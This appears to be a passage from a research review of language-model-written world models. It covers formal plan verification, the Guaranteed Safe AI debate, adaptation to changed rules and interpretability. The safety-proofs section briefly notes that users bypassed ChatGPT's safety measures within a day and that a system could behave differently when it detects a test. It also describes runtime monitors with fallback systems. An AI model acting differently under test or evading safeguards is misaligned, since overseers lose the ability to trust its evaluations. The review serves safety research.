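Often there are no recorded transitions, only a description in words. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, asked five language models to turn such descriptions into formal models of games with several players, chance and hidden information. The team had written reference models of nine simple games for comparison. Each language model generated three models of each of these games, 135 in total.

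A program first checked whether each model was consistent, for example whether the probabilities of an action's outcomes added up to 1. All but one passed. The team then matched the players, states and actions of each generated model with those of the reference and compared what could happen in the first three steps. Only 28 models agreed with the reference exactly, and the mean F1 score was 0.366.

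| Language model | Coverage | Precision | Mean F1 | Exact matches (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 9 |
| Qwen 3.8, 27B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1 |

Coverage is the share of the reference's structure that the generated model reproduces, and precision is the share of the generated model's structure that the reference supports. Precision was lower than coverage for every language model, so the language models added more structure than they left out. Some additions were clearly wrong. The rules of one game allowed only two bids and explicitly prohibited inventing others, but Claude Opus 5 introduced four and built a model with 101 states.

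Other additions may be harmless. Suppose a reference model has one state for the robot holding a spoon, while the generated model has separate states for a teaspoon and a tablespoon. If the task requires any spoon, both models support the same plans. But when the program pairs up the states, one of the two spoon states has no match and counts as an unsupported addition. The probabilities also differ, because the generated model splits a 50% chance of finding a spoon into two 25% chances.

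Djaffal and colleagues tested their scoring on ten small models they had written by hand. All ten passed every other check, but three scored only 0.68 to 0.78, mostly because they divided events more finely than the reference did.

The ranking of the language models also suggests that the score partly measures simplicity. Llama 3.3, by far the oldest of the five, had the most exact matches, while Claude Opus 5 tended to write the most elaborate world models. The language models had to answer without reasoning first, which probably lowered the scores of the newer ones. Some games had low scores whichever language model formalised them, perhaps because they can be formalised in several sensible ways.

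The 0.366 shows that passing the audit is weak evidence that a model describes the right game, though it doesn't mean that two thirds of the structure was wrong. The most useful test would be whether plans made in the generated models work in the reference games, but the team did not measure this.

In 11 open-ended scenarios about matters such as scarce resources, by contrast, four of the five language models mostly left out things the team expected rather than adding too much. An omission can be worse for safety, because a plan can't take account of a person who isn't in the world model.

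### What a checked plan guarantees

Safety requirements often concern the order of events, and temporal logic is a notation for such requirements. Suppose a robot has to heat soup and must switch the stove off before its plan ends. In temporal logic, this is

G (on(stove) → F ¬on(stove)).

G means "at every step", F means "now or at some later step", the arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". The formula requires that whenever the stove is on, it is off at some later step. A program can check this by going through the predicted states. If the robot switches the stove on at step 2 and off at step 5, the plan passes. If the robot never switches it off, the stove is still on in the last state and the plan fails. GAVEL's safety check enforces a similar requirement and adds the missing step itself.

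A plan that passes is safe in the real kitchen only if four premises hold:

- **The model is true.** The program predicts that turning the knob switches the stove off. If this stove has a child lock that blocks the knob, it stays on.
- **The grounding is right.** If the robot's "stove" refers to the front burner but the soup is on the back one, the program checks the wrong burner. Perception errors can break this premise at any time.
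- **The constraint says what people mean.** The formula allows the robot to leave the house for an hour with the stove on, as long as it comes back and switches it off.
- **The check is sound.** It must never accept a plan that breaks the constraint within the model.

A formal proof can establish the last premise, but it shows only that the plan satisfies the formula if the model is true and the symbols refer to the right things. The other premises need evidence from outside the proof, such as tests, sensor checks and people's judgement about what the constraint should be.

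There is also a practical condition. The robot has to execute the plan that passed and not some other plan.

### WALL-E's "formal guarantees"

*WALL-E 2.0* claims that turning all learned knowledge into executable code "makes the planning verifiable with formal guarantees". The passage gives no proof, and the system does not fully meet any of the premises that such guarantees require.

The world model is not known to be correct, because the learned rules miss some of the language model's wrong predictions and never check what a successful action changes. Grounding errors can also come from the scripts that convert text into fields or from an outdated scene graph.

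The published rules also contain no safety constraints. They cover when an action will fail, and leaving a stove on does not count as a failure, so an agent could follow every rule and still start a kitchen fire.

The check is not sound either. When no rule covers an action, the system relies on the language model's prediction, and some rules also depend on a language model's answers. The agent can also execute a rejected proposal once it runs out of revisions.

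A code rule that only reads fields always gives the same answer for the same state and action, and a person can read, test and fix it. This makes errors easier to find, but it doesn't show that there are none.

### The case for safety proofs

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design for building safety guarantees on world models. A world model describes how an AI system's outputs will affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a probability, for example that the chance of a reactor overheating is at most one in a million. The AI system can remain a black box, because the proof can concern its outputs alone.

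Dalrymple and colleagues argue mainly that testing can't provide enough confidence for powerful systems. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. An attacker may find weaknesses that the testers missed, and a system could behave differently when it detects a test. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

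One scale ranks world models by how much safety each would provide, from level 0 (no model) to level 5 (a proof that covers every possible world, which makes a model unnecessary). A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1. Programs written by language models could reach level 2 or 3, and possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. A strong argument for code world models over purely neural ones is that an expert can read the program and find, for example, that it models a freezer incorrectly.

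The proposal also allows for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that provably meets the specification will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 50 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, this lower bound is about 95%.

But ε has to hold for the states the plan passes through. An error rate measured on random transitions can be far too low, as it was for the chess programs, which passed their replay checks without a single error. To use this formula, one therefore has to test the model on the system's own plans, but the system may produce new kinds of plans after the test.

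Proofs also vary in strength. A sound bound is a proven upper limit on a probability. With a weaker guarantee, one can show only that an estimate would approach the right value if a computer ran for long enough, not how close it is now. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), the plan for a British government research programme on this approach, widened its scope to include such estimates if developers also train the system against deliberate attempts to find errors. This change makes the goal more achievable but the word "guaranteed" less accurate.

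### Can a world model be good enough?

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proving something about a model does not prove it about the world. When the rover Perseverance landed on Mars, its engineers had a guarantee that the software would run as designed, but not that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software.

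*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, accepts that every model is imperfect but argues that a model doesn't have to be exact. It can be a sound overapproximation, which means that it allows everything that can really happen and possibly more. For example, a model may predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If this is true, a proof based on it holds, even though the model can't predict the exact temperature. Similarly, one could show that a virus can't infect people by showing that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, without simulating a human body. Because this test is cautious, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

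This answers the objection that models are too imprecise, but not the worry that they are incomplete. The chess programs were not sound overapproximations because they ruled out an outcome that could happen, and neither the replay check nor the language model that wrote them revealed this omission. A cautious model is safe only if there is good reason to think nothing important is missing from it.

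For this reason, the reply adds a monitor as a second safeguard. While the system runs, the monitor compares the observations with the model's predictions and switches to a simple backup system if they disagree. This helps when there is time to recover, but not if the error has already caused an explosion. If the child lock keeps the stove on, for example, the robot can notice and call for help.

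Dickson also doubts that guarantees could cover more than short periods. According to the reply, short periods can be enough. In one design, the verifier only has to prove that after the next two steps, the backup could still make the system safe. For example, a robot could follow any plan, however complicated, as long as "switch everything off and stop" would still work at each point. The verifier then doesn't have to predict the whole day, although someone still has to prove that the backup works.

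Dickson and the reply also disagree about how much AI can help. Dickson accepts that AI will speed up the proofs, but argues that writing the model and the specification is harder. According to the reply, AI should help with these too, and WorldCoder is early evidence of this. More recent results support both sides. Language models now write working programs for unfamiliar games in minutes. But Djaffal and colleagues found that consistent models often differ from what people intended, and in the chess experiments, language models did not always detect a missing rule even when the data contradicted them. People who rely on AI-written models would still have to audit them, which is slow and needs expertise.

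The reply's most general argument is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and it is an advantage over tests whose assumptions are unwritten. It is a reason to use explicit models, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that they can provide guarantees.

The hardest cases involve people. The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich objects that safety in an open world can't be proved, because nobody can fully measure what they don't know. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks more specifically how anyone could write a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the proof to hold for every behaviour in the set. The larger the set, the fewer plans pass. If it includes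 someone switching the stove back on after the robot has left, no plan can guarantee that the stove stays off.

The reply largely concedes this point. It recommends the approach for well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. It also argues that securing software and infrastructure would be valuable even if the method had no other use. A household robot falls in between, because its developers could prove a good deal about the stove but much less about the family that uses it.

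## Do these agents adapt faster to new rules?

An agent that stores its knowledge as explicit rules could in principle adapt to a new environment by changing a few of them. How well this works depends on what the agent has to adjust to. It may only lack knowledge, as when a robot in a new kitchen has to find out which cupboard holds the plates. It may instead start with a belief that is false in the new environment, such as that cows are harmless, and have to unlearn it. The environment's rules can also change after the agent has learned them, and then it has to notice that what it learned is out of date.

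Most experiments, including NeSyS's run with 100 training transitions and OneLife's single-episode run, test agents in unfamiliar environments. Mars, a survival game with altered rules, mainly tests whether agents can unlearn what they already assume. Fewer experiments test whether an agent notices that the rules have changed.

### A quick edit and a slow policy

*Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) introduced WorldCloner, an early system for coping with sudden changes. In one test, an agent in a small grid had learned to fetch a yellow key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. Then the rules changed so that only a blue key opened the door.

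WorldCloner has a symbolic world model and a neural policy, a network that chooses the actions. Each rule in the world model consists of an action, the range of situations in which it applies, and its effect. When a prediction fails, a program can use that single observation to add a rule or split the range of an existing one to account for the exception. A neural world model may need many examples of the same event, and training on them can also worsen predictions that were right.

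The policy still has to learn from the edited rules, so WorldCloner retrains it on a mix of 60% real steps and 40% simulated with the rules. The table shows how many real steps the agents needed after each change to reach 95% of their eventual performance, averaged over three runs. PPO is a standard learning algorithm that uses no world model, and DreamerV2 learns a neural one.

| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
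|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Safe lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |
| Deadly lava becomes safe | 139,000 | never adapted | 83,000 |

So the agent could correct a rule after one observation but needed nearly a million steps to change its behaviour. DreamerV2 adapted to the new key in about half as many steps, although it updated its policy more than 200 times as often. WALL-E and XENON avoid the delay between correcting a rule and acting on it because they consult their rules or graph whenever they plan, so an edit can affect the next action.

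Editing rules is less efficient when several changes interact. Suppose three rules have changed and each has four possible versions. An agent that can test each rule separately needs at most 12 attempts. If it can only test all three together, by seeing whether a plan that depends on them succeeds, it may have to try 64 combinations.

Editing the rules also doesn't help if they can't express the change. In one Mars world, cows shoot arrows that reduce the agent's health even if its action succeeds. WALL-E's code rules can't describe this damage because they only predict that an action will fail.

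### Mars, world by world

Each altered Mars world changes the terrain, the survival rules, the tasks or several of these at once. Altered tasks affect, for example, what mining yields and what a table is made of, but tools still require their usual materials, such as wood for a wooden pickaxe.

The table below gives average rewards, with standard deviations, from *WALL-E 2.0*. IfR (induction from reflection) is Tang and colleagues' agent, which keeps its rules in natural language. DreamerV3 is a newer version of DreamerV2. The two language-model agents had nine trials in each world and DreamerV3 had 20. The standard errors in the last column are based on the spread across the nine trials.

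| Altered rules | DreamerV3 | IfR | WALL-E 2.0 | WALL-E's lead over IfR (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 ± 1.6 | 9.0 ± 2.3 | 9.5 ± 2.1 | 0.5 (1.0) |
| Terrain | 9.3 ± 2.2 | 8.0 ± 3.7 | 10.7 ± 2.6 | 2.7 (1.5) |
| Survival | 8.6 ± 4.1 | 7.7 ± 3.7 | 13.8 ± 4.4 | 6.1 (1.9) |
| Tasks | 8.8 ± 2.8 | 5.6 ± 2.9 | 6.4 ± 2.9 | 0.8 (1.4) |
| Terrain and survival | 7.1 ± 2.1 | 6.8 ± 1.9 | 5.5 ± 2.7 | −1.3 (1.1) |
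| Terrain and tasks | 6.6 ± 0.7 | 6.9 ± 1.8 | 5.8 ± 2.2 | −1.1 (0.9) |
| Survival and tasks | 9.6 ± 3.4 | 3.3 ± 1.4 | 3.2 ± 1.4 | −0.1 (0.7) |
| All three | 5.1 ± 1.8 | 0.1 ± 0.5 | 1.3 ± 1.6 | 1.2 (0.6) |
| Average of the seven altered worlds | 7.9 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 1.2 (0.5) |

A lead of less than about two standard errors could easily be chance. By this standard, WALL-E 2.0 was clearly better on average and in the survival world, and the result in the world with all three changes was borderline. The results don't show which agent was better in the other worlds, including the two where IfR's reward was more than a point higher.

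The survival world accounts for nearly three quarters of WALL-E's average lead, which shrinks from 1.2 to about 0.4 without it. WALL-E also earned more there than in the ordinary game (13.8 against 9.5), while IfR and DreamerV3 earned less. This is odd, because learning the altered rules should only bring an agent back to its usual level, unless the altered world is easier for it. The rules printed in *WALL-E 2.0* don't explain the gain, since they cover making, placing and mining, but not cows or health. The team attributes the large spread in scores to the starting position, because the agent soon dies if many cows appear near it and otherwise does well.

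Altered tasks are the hardest test of unlearning because they contradict much of what a language model knows about such games. In the four worlds that include them, WALL-E 2.0 averaged 4.2 and IfR 4.0, so the code rules and graphs brought no measurable benefit. DreamerV3 averaged 7.5. The WALL-E team suggests that its rules suit specific mechanisms but don't fully capture more complex ones, which would explain why the gains were smaller when several things changed at once.

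Writing rules as code doesn't explain the average lead by itself, because WALL-E 2.0 without its graphs earned 5.1, slightly less than IfR.

### 5,600 steps against a million

DreamerV3 earned the highest average reward but trained for 1,000,000 steps in each world. WALL-E 2.0 reached about 85% of that reward with 5,600 steps, 0.56% as many.

However, the two agents started with very different knowledge. DreamerV3 had to learn from scratch that pickaxes break stone, whereas a language model has read about it. WALL-E's agent scored 3.6 before it had learned any rules, more than half of its final 6.7. PPO, which started from scratch like DreamerV3, averaged 0.0 after a million steps. WALL-E's 5,600 steps account only for the rise from 3.6 to 6.7 and don't include the language model's training.

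The agents also received different observations. The trained agents saw images and had to learn what a tree looks like. The language-model agents received text with the objects' names and coordinates, and WALL-E used named fields such as "near_objects" and "inventory". This difference favours WALL-E by an amount that can't be determined from the step counts.

WALL-E's steps may not be equivalent to DreamerV3's either. Crafter has 17 basic actions, while WALL-E can give commands such as mining several blocks or exploring in one direction for many steps. If the 5,600 steps are commands, the agent took more than 5,600 steps in the game. But even at ten game steps per command, it would have needed only 56,000, about an eighteenth of DreamerV3's total.

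DreamerV3 also had no assumptions to unlearn, such as that cows are harmless, because it trained separately in each world. Tang and colleagues therefore include the trained agents only as a reference and compare mainly the language-model agents with one another. The raw comparison is still useful for practical questions, such as which system to use in a new environment when experience is hard to collect, and WALL-E does well in it. But it can't show whether the advantage comes from explicit rules or from pretraining.

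### XENON under altered recipes

XENON's tests isolate unlearning better because they keep the language model the same and vary only how mistakes are corrected. Lee and colleagues changed the required items, the required actions or both in the text version of Minecraft. The agent's initial knowledge was enough to obtain 16 of the 67 goal items under the original rules, but only nine under the most heavily changed ones. The table shows the share of items whose requirements were correct after 3,000 steps, averaged over 15 runs.

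| Who corrects requirements? | Who corrects actions? | Ordinary rules | Altered requirements | Altered actions | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XENON's algorithm | XENON's algorithm | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| XENON's algorithm | language model | 93% | 93% | 12% | 12% |
| language model | XENON's algorithm | 57% | 30% | 57% | 29% |
| nobody | XENON's algorithm | 53% | 13% | 53% | 13% |
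| nobody | nobody | 46% | 13% | 19% | 11% |

The language model corrected actions well under ordinary rules, presumably because it already considered the right action plausible. When the right action contradicted its knowledge, asking it for a correction was no better than doing nothing. With requirements, however, it helped somewhat after the rules changed, raising accuracy from 13% to 30%.

These rule changes don't affect XENON's algorithm because it relies on counts of failures, not on how plausible an action seems. The test also didn't use an error-prone controller, which would have added failures unrelated to the rules.

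### Storing corrections as sentences

Ren, Yao and colleagues (2026) present WorldMind in *Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning*. Like WALL-E, WorldMind learns from prediction errors, but it writes the corrections as sentences. Before each action, the agent predicts in words what will happen. A language model then compares the prediction with the outcome and writes a rule if they contradict each other. For example, an agent that fails to put down an object because it is too far away learns that it must first go to the destination. WorldMind also turns successful attempts into short workflows. For each new task, it retrieves the two most relevant entries and adds them to the prompt.

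The team tested WorldMind on EB-ALFRED and EB-Habitat, two sets of simulated household tasks. The table gives success rates.

| What the agent stores | GPT-3.5, EB-ALFRED | GPT-3.5, EB-Habitat | GPT-4.1-mini, EB-ALFRED | GPT-4.1-mini, EB-Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.4% | 43.6% | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| Rules from prediction errors | 42.4% | 45.2% | 46.4% | 47.6% |
| Workflows from successes | 44.8% | 47.2% | 48.8% | 48.4% |
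| Both | 48.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% | 50.8% |

Ren and colleagues credit the rules with the larger improvement in success, but in their results the workflows did better in all four comparisons. Adding the rules to the workflows still raised success by 0.4 to 3.2 points. Other failures replaced many of those the rules prevented. With GPT-3.5 on EB-Habitat, failures from invalid actions fell from 105 to 67, while failures from running out of time rose from 4 to 30.

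As in WALL-E, unchecked rules hurt performance. On three groups of EB-ALFRED tasks, the agent completed 58.9% of subgoals with the full system, 45.0% with no stored experience, and 33.9% when it stored rules and workflows without comparing predictions with outcomes.

A different language model can also use the stored sentences, which is another advantage over retraining. GPT-4.1-mini reached 54.2% on EB-Habitat with experience collected by GPT-3.5, a higher score than with its own experience. These experiments show that an agent can learn an unfamiliar simulator. But the household rules mostly agree with common sense, so the results are little evidence of whether an agent would give up a firm belief. WorldMind's published update formula only adds rules, so if a door later needed a different key, the old rule would remain in the store and the agent might retrieve it.

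### Noticing that a rule has changed

A method that is good at unlearning can be slow to detect a change in the rules. XENON, for example, counts each action's successes and failures, so an action that has worked 50 times without failing would have to fail 52 times before the agent ruled it out.

WALL-E would have trouble learning a changed rule because it discards any rule that conflicts with a recorded transition. If a wooden pickaxe had mined stone many times and then stopped working, the old successes would contradict the new rule, and WALL-E would reject it unless those records were dropped first. The replay check for code world models has the same weakness, since no program can reproduce both outcomes if the state and action are identical. Keeping only recent transitions would help, but the agent would also lose its evidence about rare events.

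WorldCloner stops learning once it has mastered an environment and resumes when the same rule fails twice in a row. This works in a grid world where nothing is random. If an action failed by chance 20% of the time, two failures in a row would occur about once every 30 attempts, so most of the times WorldCloner resumed learning, no rule would have changed.

Such a trigger doesn't help if the agent never encounters the change. When the deadly lava became safe, WorldCloner took more than 25,000 steps to react, because its old route around the lava still worked. DreamerV2 never found the shortcut. Its world model kept predicting that the lava was deadly, so the agent kept avoiding it and never got the data that could have corrected the prediction.

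*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether people and language models notice when rules change. In its WorldTest protocol, an agent first explores an environment without rewards, resetting it whenever it likes, and then solves a problem in a modified version. The AutumnBench benchmark contains 43 small grid worlds, including simulated plant growth and the game Nim. In the change-detection task, a rule changes while the agent is acting, and the agent must report the first step at which something differs from what the old rules predict. It gets full credit for the exact step, partial credit for a later one and none for an earlier one. The other tasks are predicting hidden parts of a scene and reaching a goal.

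The 517 human participants did better than all five language models on all three types of task. The models were Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and a large version of Qwen3. All five have since had stronger successors, so the results don't show how large the gap is today.

The scoring also favors humans. About 20 people attempted each problem, and the human score is the 80th percentile of their results, which the team chose to represent an engaged participant. On a problem scored as right or wrong, the human score is perfect even if only five of the 20 succeed. Each model had one attempt. However, people had to react in real time, while the models had no time limit.

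The records of how people and models explored are more informative than their scores. People used about an eighth of their actions to reset the environment and another eighth to wait and watch. After a reset, they often repeated a similar sequence of actions, as one would to test a guess. No model spent more than 7% of its actions on resets and waiting combined, and Claude never reset 31 of the 43 environments. Warrier and colleagues also found that models sometimes recognised that new observations contradicted the rules they had learned but relied on those rules anyway, mostly when predicting hidden parts.

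AutumnBench tested language models without explicit world models, so it doesn't show whether adding them would help. In principle, a world model should help a great deal with detecting rule changes. In the 26 worlds without randomness, a program with the correct original rules could run alongside the environment and report the first mismatch, which is the answer the task requires. But a learned program makes mistakes, and each one looks like a rule change. If it predicted each step correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, it would raise a false alarm within 100 steps about 63% of the time.

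## Does a readable model make plans understandable?

A person can open a list of rules and read it, which nobody can do with the weights of a neural network. Developers therefore often call symbolic world models interpretable, and *WALL-E 2.0* names "interpretable planning" as one of its advances. The word can refer to at least four abilities, and researchers could test each one:

- **Reading:** a person can work out what the model predicts in a given situation.
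- **Predicting:** a person who has read the model can foresee what the agent will do.
- **Tracing:** after a failure, a person can find the part that caused it.
- **Repairing:** a person can correct that part without breaking others.

### The whole model or its parts

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes understanding a whole model from understanding its parts. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.

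Rules don't guarantee either property. Lipton argues that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Developers can limit a model's size. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which still uses Lipton's categories, caps the depth of its decision trees, and WALL-E 2.0 limits the number of rules by pruning them. WALL-E 2.0's published lists contain nine rules for Mars and twelve for ALFWorld, few enough to read in one sitting.

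PoE-World's program for Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000 lines and is at best decomposable. Each of its small programs may be clear, but the combined prediction also depends on the weights given to them.

Lipton also distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed for one prediction. A decision tree can be huge although each prediction follows only one branch. In planning, the model is often small but choosing a move takes many predictions. The stone-taking game needed only five short functions, but a planner for a longer game can run 200,000 predictions before a single move. A person could read the whole program, check any one prediction by hand, and still not know which move the planner will choose.

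### One rejected action

Suppose an agent in Mars has the materials for a stone pickaxe and proposes to make one, but no table is nearby. Three of the published rules apply to making things.

| Rule | What it reads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | the action and the list of nearby objects | rejects the action and suggests moving closer to a table |
| 7 | the action, the inventory and a language model's answer about the recipe | depends on the answer |
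| 8 | the action, the nearby objects, the inventory and the recipe in the knowledge graph | rejects the action and suggests moving closer to a table |

Rule 6 is easy to read. It looks for the word "table" in a list of nearby objects and returns "failed" if the word is missing. But the list is less clear than it seems, because the game decides how close an object must be to count as nearby and the rule doesn't define it. Lipton argues more generally that decomposable models are only as clear as their inputs.

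A reader can predict that the world model will reject the pickaxe, but not what the agent will do next. It might walk back to an old table, place a new one or give up on the pickaxe. The language model makes that choice, and the rules don't include its reasons.

If only rule 6 fires, the rejection is easy to trace because any error must be in either the list of nearby objects or the rule. When several rules fire, it is harder to tell which one shaped the agent's next proposal. The published algorithm passes on one message and one suggestion but doesn't specify how the program chooses between or combines the rules' outputs.

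The overlap causes the most trouble when the world model needs repair. If a new world allowed crafting without a table, deleting rule 6 would change nothing, because rule 8 makes the same check. Correcting a recipe in the knowledge graph might not help either, because rule 7 receives the graph as an input but never uses it. If the language model's recipe were wrong, rule 7 would still reject the action.

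Rule 8 rejects everything that rule 6 rejects, so a single run of the greedy selection would never keep both. The published list probably combines several rounds of learning. It is also longer than the six-rule set in the team's pruning test.

Reading a rule in English instead of Python can also lead to wrong expectations about an action. In the English version of one ALFWorld rule, the action fails if the food is not in the microwave. The code instead checks whether the agent is standing at the microwave, which is the correct condition.

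### When the facts are wrong

In Mars, the game supplies the list of nearby objects. If a robot that builds its own list overlooks the table, rule 6 still produces a clear but false explanation. Incomplete or wrong starting states like this caused nearly all the remaining failures in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*.

A scene graph can also look complete to a person but lack information a program needs. When Bai and Xiong used a vision-language model to build scene graphs for VisualPatchWorld, the model recovered the objects and their relations but not their coordinates. A program can't calculate a push from "the block is near the pusher", even though a reader would understand it.

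### Does a variable called "fuel" represent fuel?

Readable models owe much of their clarity to English names. Drew McDermott's *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) warns that such names can mislead even the people who choose them. In a passage quoted in the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023), McDermott writes that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". He suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something.

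In WALL-E 2.0, a language model chose the names, and some of them fail this test. One rule for mining stone contains a variable called "better_tool_exists". To set it, the rule queries a language model on whether each inventory item other than a wooden pickaxe is better than a wooden pickaxe. The inventory can also contain saplings and swords. If the model answers yes for a stone sword, the rule lets the agent try to mine stone without any pickaxe.

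The label "requires" in the knowledge graph is also ambiguous. In the paper's definition, the link runs from a material to the product that needs it. In the example given to the language model, it runs the other way, from a wooden sword to the table it requires. The code that reads the links therefore has to determine which item requires the other, because the label alone doesn't specify it.

The best reply to McDermott is that anyone can check the consequences of an executable symbol. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) provides a good test of this reply. Tycho is an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player must discover each game's rules and goal without instructions. In the version relevant here, a language model called the actor chooses the moves and can ask another, the builder, to write or repair a Python model of the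 game.

For a game called ls20, the builder wrote a program of 1,319 lines with a counter named "fuel". The counter falls as the player moves, and certain rings refill it. Renaming it "G0034" throughout would not change the program's predictions. The program has no rule for running out of fuel, so the player carries on when the counter is empty. In the real game, a player who acts with an empty counter can lose a life and have to restart the level.

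A reader who trusted the name would probably assume that running out had some effect, but the program had no rule for it. The program passed the replay check on all 394 transitions, but the check covered only the successful attempt at each level, so it didn't reveal the omission. Lehmann and colleagues found it by comparing the program with the game's source code. Seven of the 15 items they compared matched, and most of the others involved lookup tables, approximations or level-specific data.

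In the same game, observed behaviour refuted one of the builder's labels. The player carries a 3-by-3 pattern, which the builder encoded as a number, and touching a certain object changes it. The first contact turned 179 into 461, and the object's own pattern was encoded as 282. Since 179 + 282 = 461, the builder proposed addition in its notes. With nine cells, the numbers wrap around at 512, so under addition a second contact should have given 461 + 282 − 512 = 231. It gave 413, and the builder eventually replaced addition with a table of 24 patterns and their successors. The later comparison confirmed that this table was right for every pattern the game allows.

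This reply is weaker when a program passes names back to a language model. Renaming "table" in WALL-E 2.0 would change the advice the agent reads, and renaming a pickaxe would change the answers to the rules' queries. XENON guesses recipes from items with similar names. English names let such systems use general knowledge, which helps unless the environment contradicts it.

### The patrol that did not move away

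The clearest example of tracing and repair comes from tu93, another of Tycho's games, played with GPT-5.6 Sol. The player has to reach a green goal. Level 8 combines moving orange patrols, two red hazards that face in particular directions, and a chaser that follows the player's trail.

The builder's program had matched every observation so far. It predicted that the player could safely step into a patrol's cell because the patrol would move out of the way. The player stepped in and survived, but the animation showed that contact from the side had made the patrol explode and disappear before anything else moved. The resulting picture contradicted the prediction and revealed a combat rule that the program lacked.

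The builder added the rule that contact from the side destroys a patrol. The repaired program reproduced all 168 recorded transitions exactly, including the 17 from the current level. A breadth-first search, which tries shorter plans before longer ones, then visited 33 states and found a shortest route of 12 actions. The route was to destroy the two red hazards one after the other and then enter the goal. The actor followed the whole route and completed the level.

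WALL-E's method would have missed this error, because it checks only predictions of success or failure, and the program had correctly predicted that the move was safe. Comparing the whole predicted picture with the observed one exposed the mistake and narrowed it down to one kind of contact. The earlier transitions were then used to test the repair for side effects. But the language model that read and repaired the program had also written it, so the episode shows that the program was usable by its author, which is easier to achieve than making it understandable to someone else.

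An agent can't always fix a fault that has been found. In a third game, sk48, Claude Opus 4.8 built a program that repeatedly reproduced the observed moves exactly, but no level had ended during play, so the goal was unknown. The agent tried several possible goals based on symbols on the screen, such as arranging coloured blocks in a row, and planned a route to each. After 13 calls to the builder and 314 actions, it hadn't finished any levels. Because Tycho's programs keep the goal separate from the rules of movement, the fault was easy to locate, but the agent lacked the evidence to correct it.

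### How often repairs work

Lehmann and colleagues also measured how soon the program predicted correctly again after a wrong prediction and a call to the builder for a repair. They tested this across the 25 public games with Claude Opus 4.8, with one run for each policy.

| What starts a repair | Next prediction correct | A correct prediction within five |
|---|---|---|
| The actor asks for it | 29 of 73 (40%) | 35 of 73 (48%) |
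| A failed check triggers it automatically | 354 of 531 (67%) | 503 of 531 (95%) |

So the episode in tu93 was tidier than most. The figures don't show that one edit fixed the cause, since the five predictions can include another call to the builder and the next situation may have been easier. The figures also exclude cases the team couldn't evaluate.

Some errors hardly affect the plan. In a later study with four newer models and automatic repair, 31% to 45% of the plans that completed a level contradicted an observation along the way. The builder repaired the program, and the agent continued with the same sequence of actions. Someone debugging an agent would therefore have to find out which of its many mismatches affected its behaviour.

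Edits can also have side effects, as some repairs to the chess programs did. In a less obvious example, Bai and Xiong's system revised its programs over four rounds and kept a revision only if it predicted held-out recordings better. With Qwen3-Coder, one of the three language models, this raised success with the two-link arm from 84% to 100% but lowered success in moving a cube from 71% to 61%. Each task had its own program, so the changes to the arm's program didn't cause the drop. The revised cube program predicted the recordings better than the one it replaced but led to worse plans.

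### Who can use a readable model?

Most of the evidence that readable models help people comes from developers. Bai and Xiong found the mistaken law for the robot arm's fingertip by reading the programs that earlier methods had generated. In their own method, the language model writes a law's form and an optimiser fits its constants, which also makes faults easier to trace. If even the best-fitting program predicts badly, they conclude that none of the candidates contained the right mechanism. That is a reasonable first suspicion, although the optimiser could also have failed to find good constants.

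The audit of ls20 likewise shows that experts can check a program of more than a thousand lines rule by rule, but those experts had built the system and could compare the program with the game's source code. Neither *WALL-E 2.0* nor Lehmann and colleagues report a test of whether other people could use the models to predict or debug an agent. The human results that Lehmann and colleagues include come from people who played the games rather than read the programs.

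Such a test would be fairly easy to design. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured how well people understood mathematical formulas by asking multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and about how it behaved when one variable changed. For a world model, participants could read the rules for making a pickaxe, look at a state, and predict both the model's output and the agent's next action. Researchers could then plant an error in one rule, measure how long participants took to find it, and check whether their corrections broke anything else. A control group would do the same with only the agent's actions and written reasoning.

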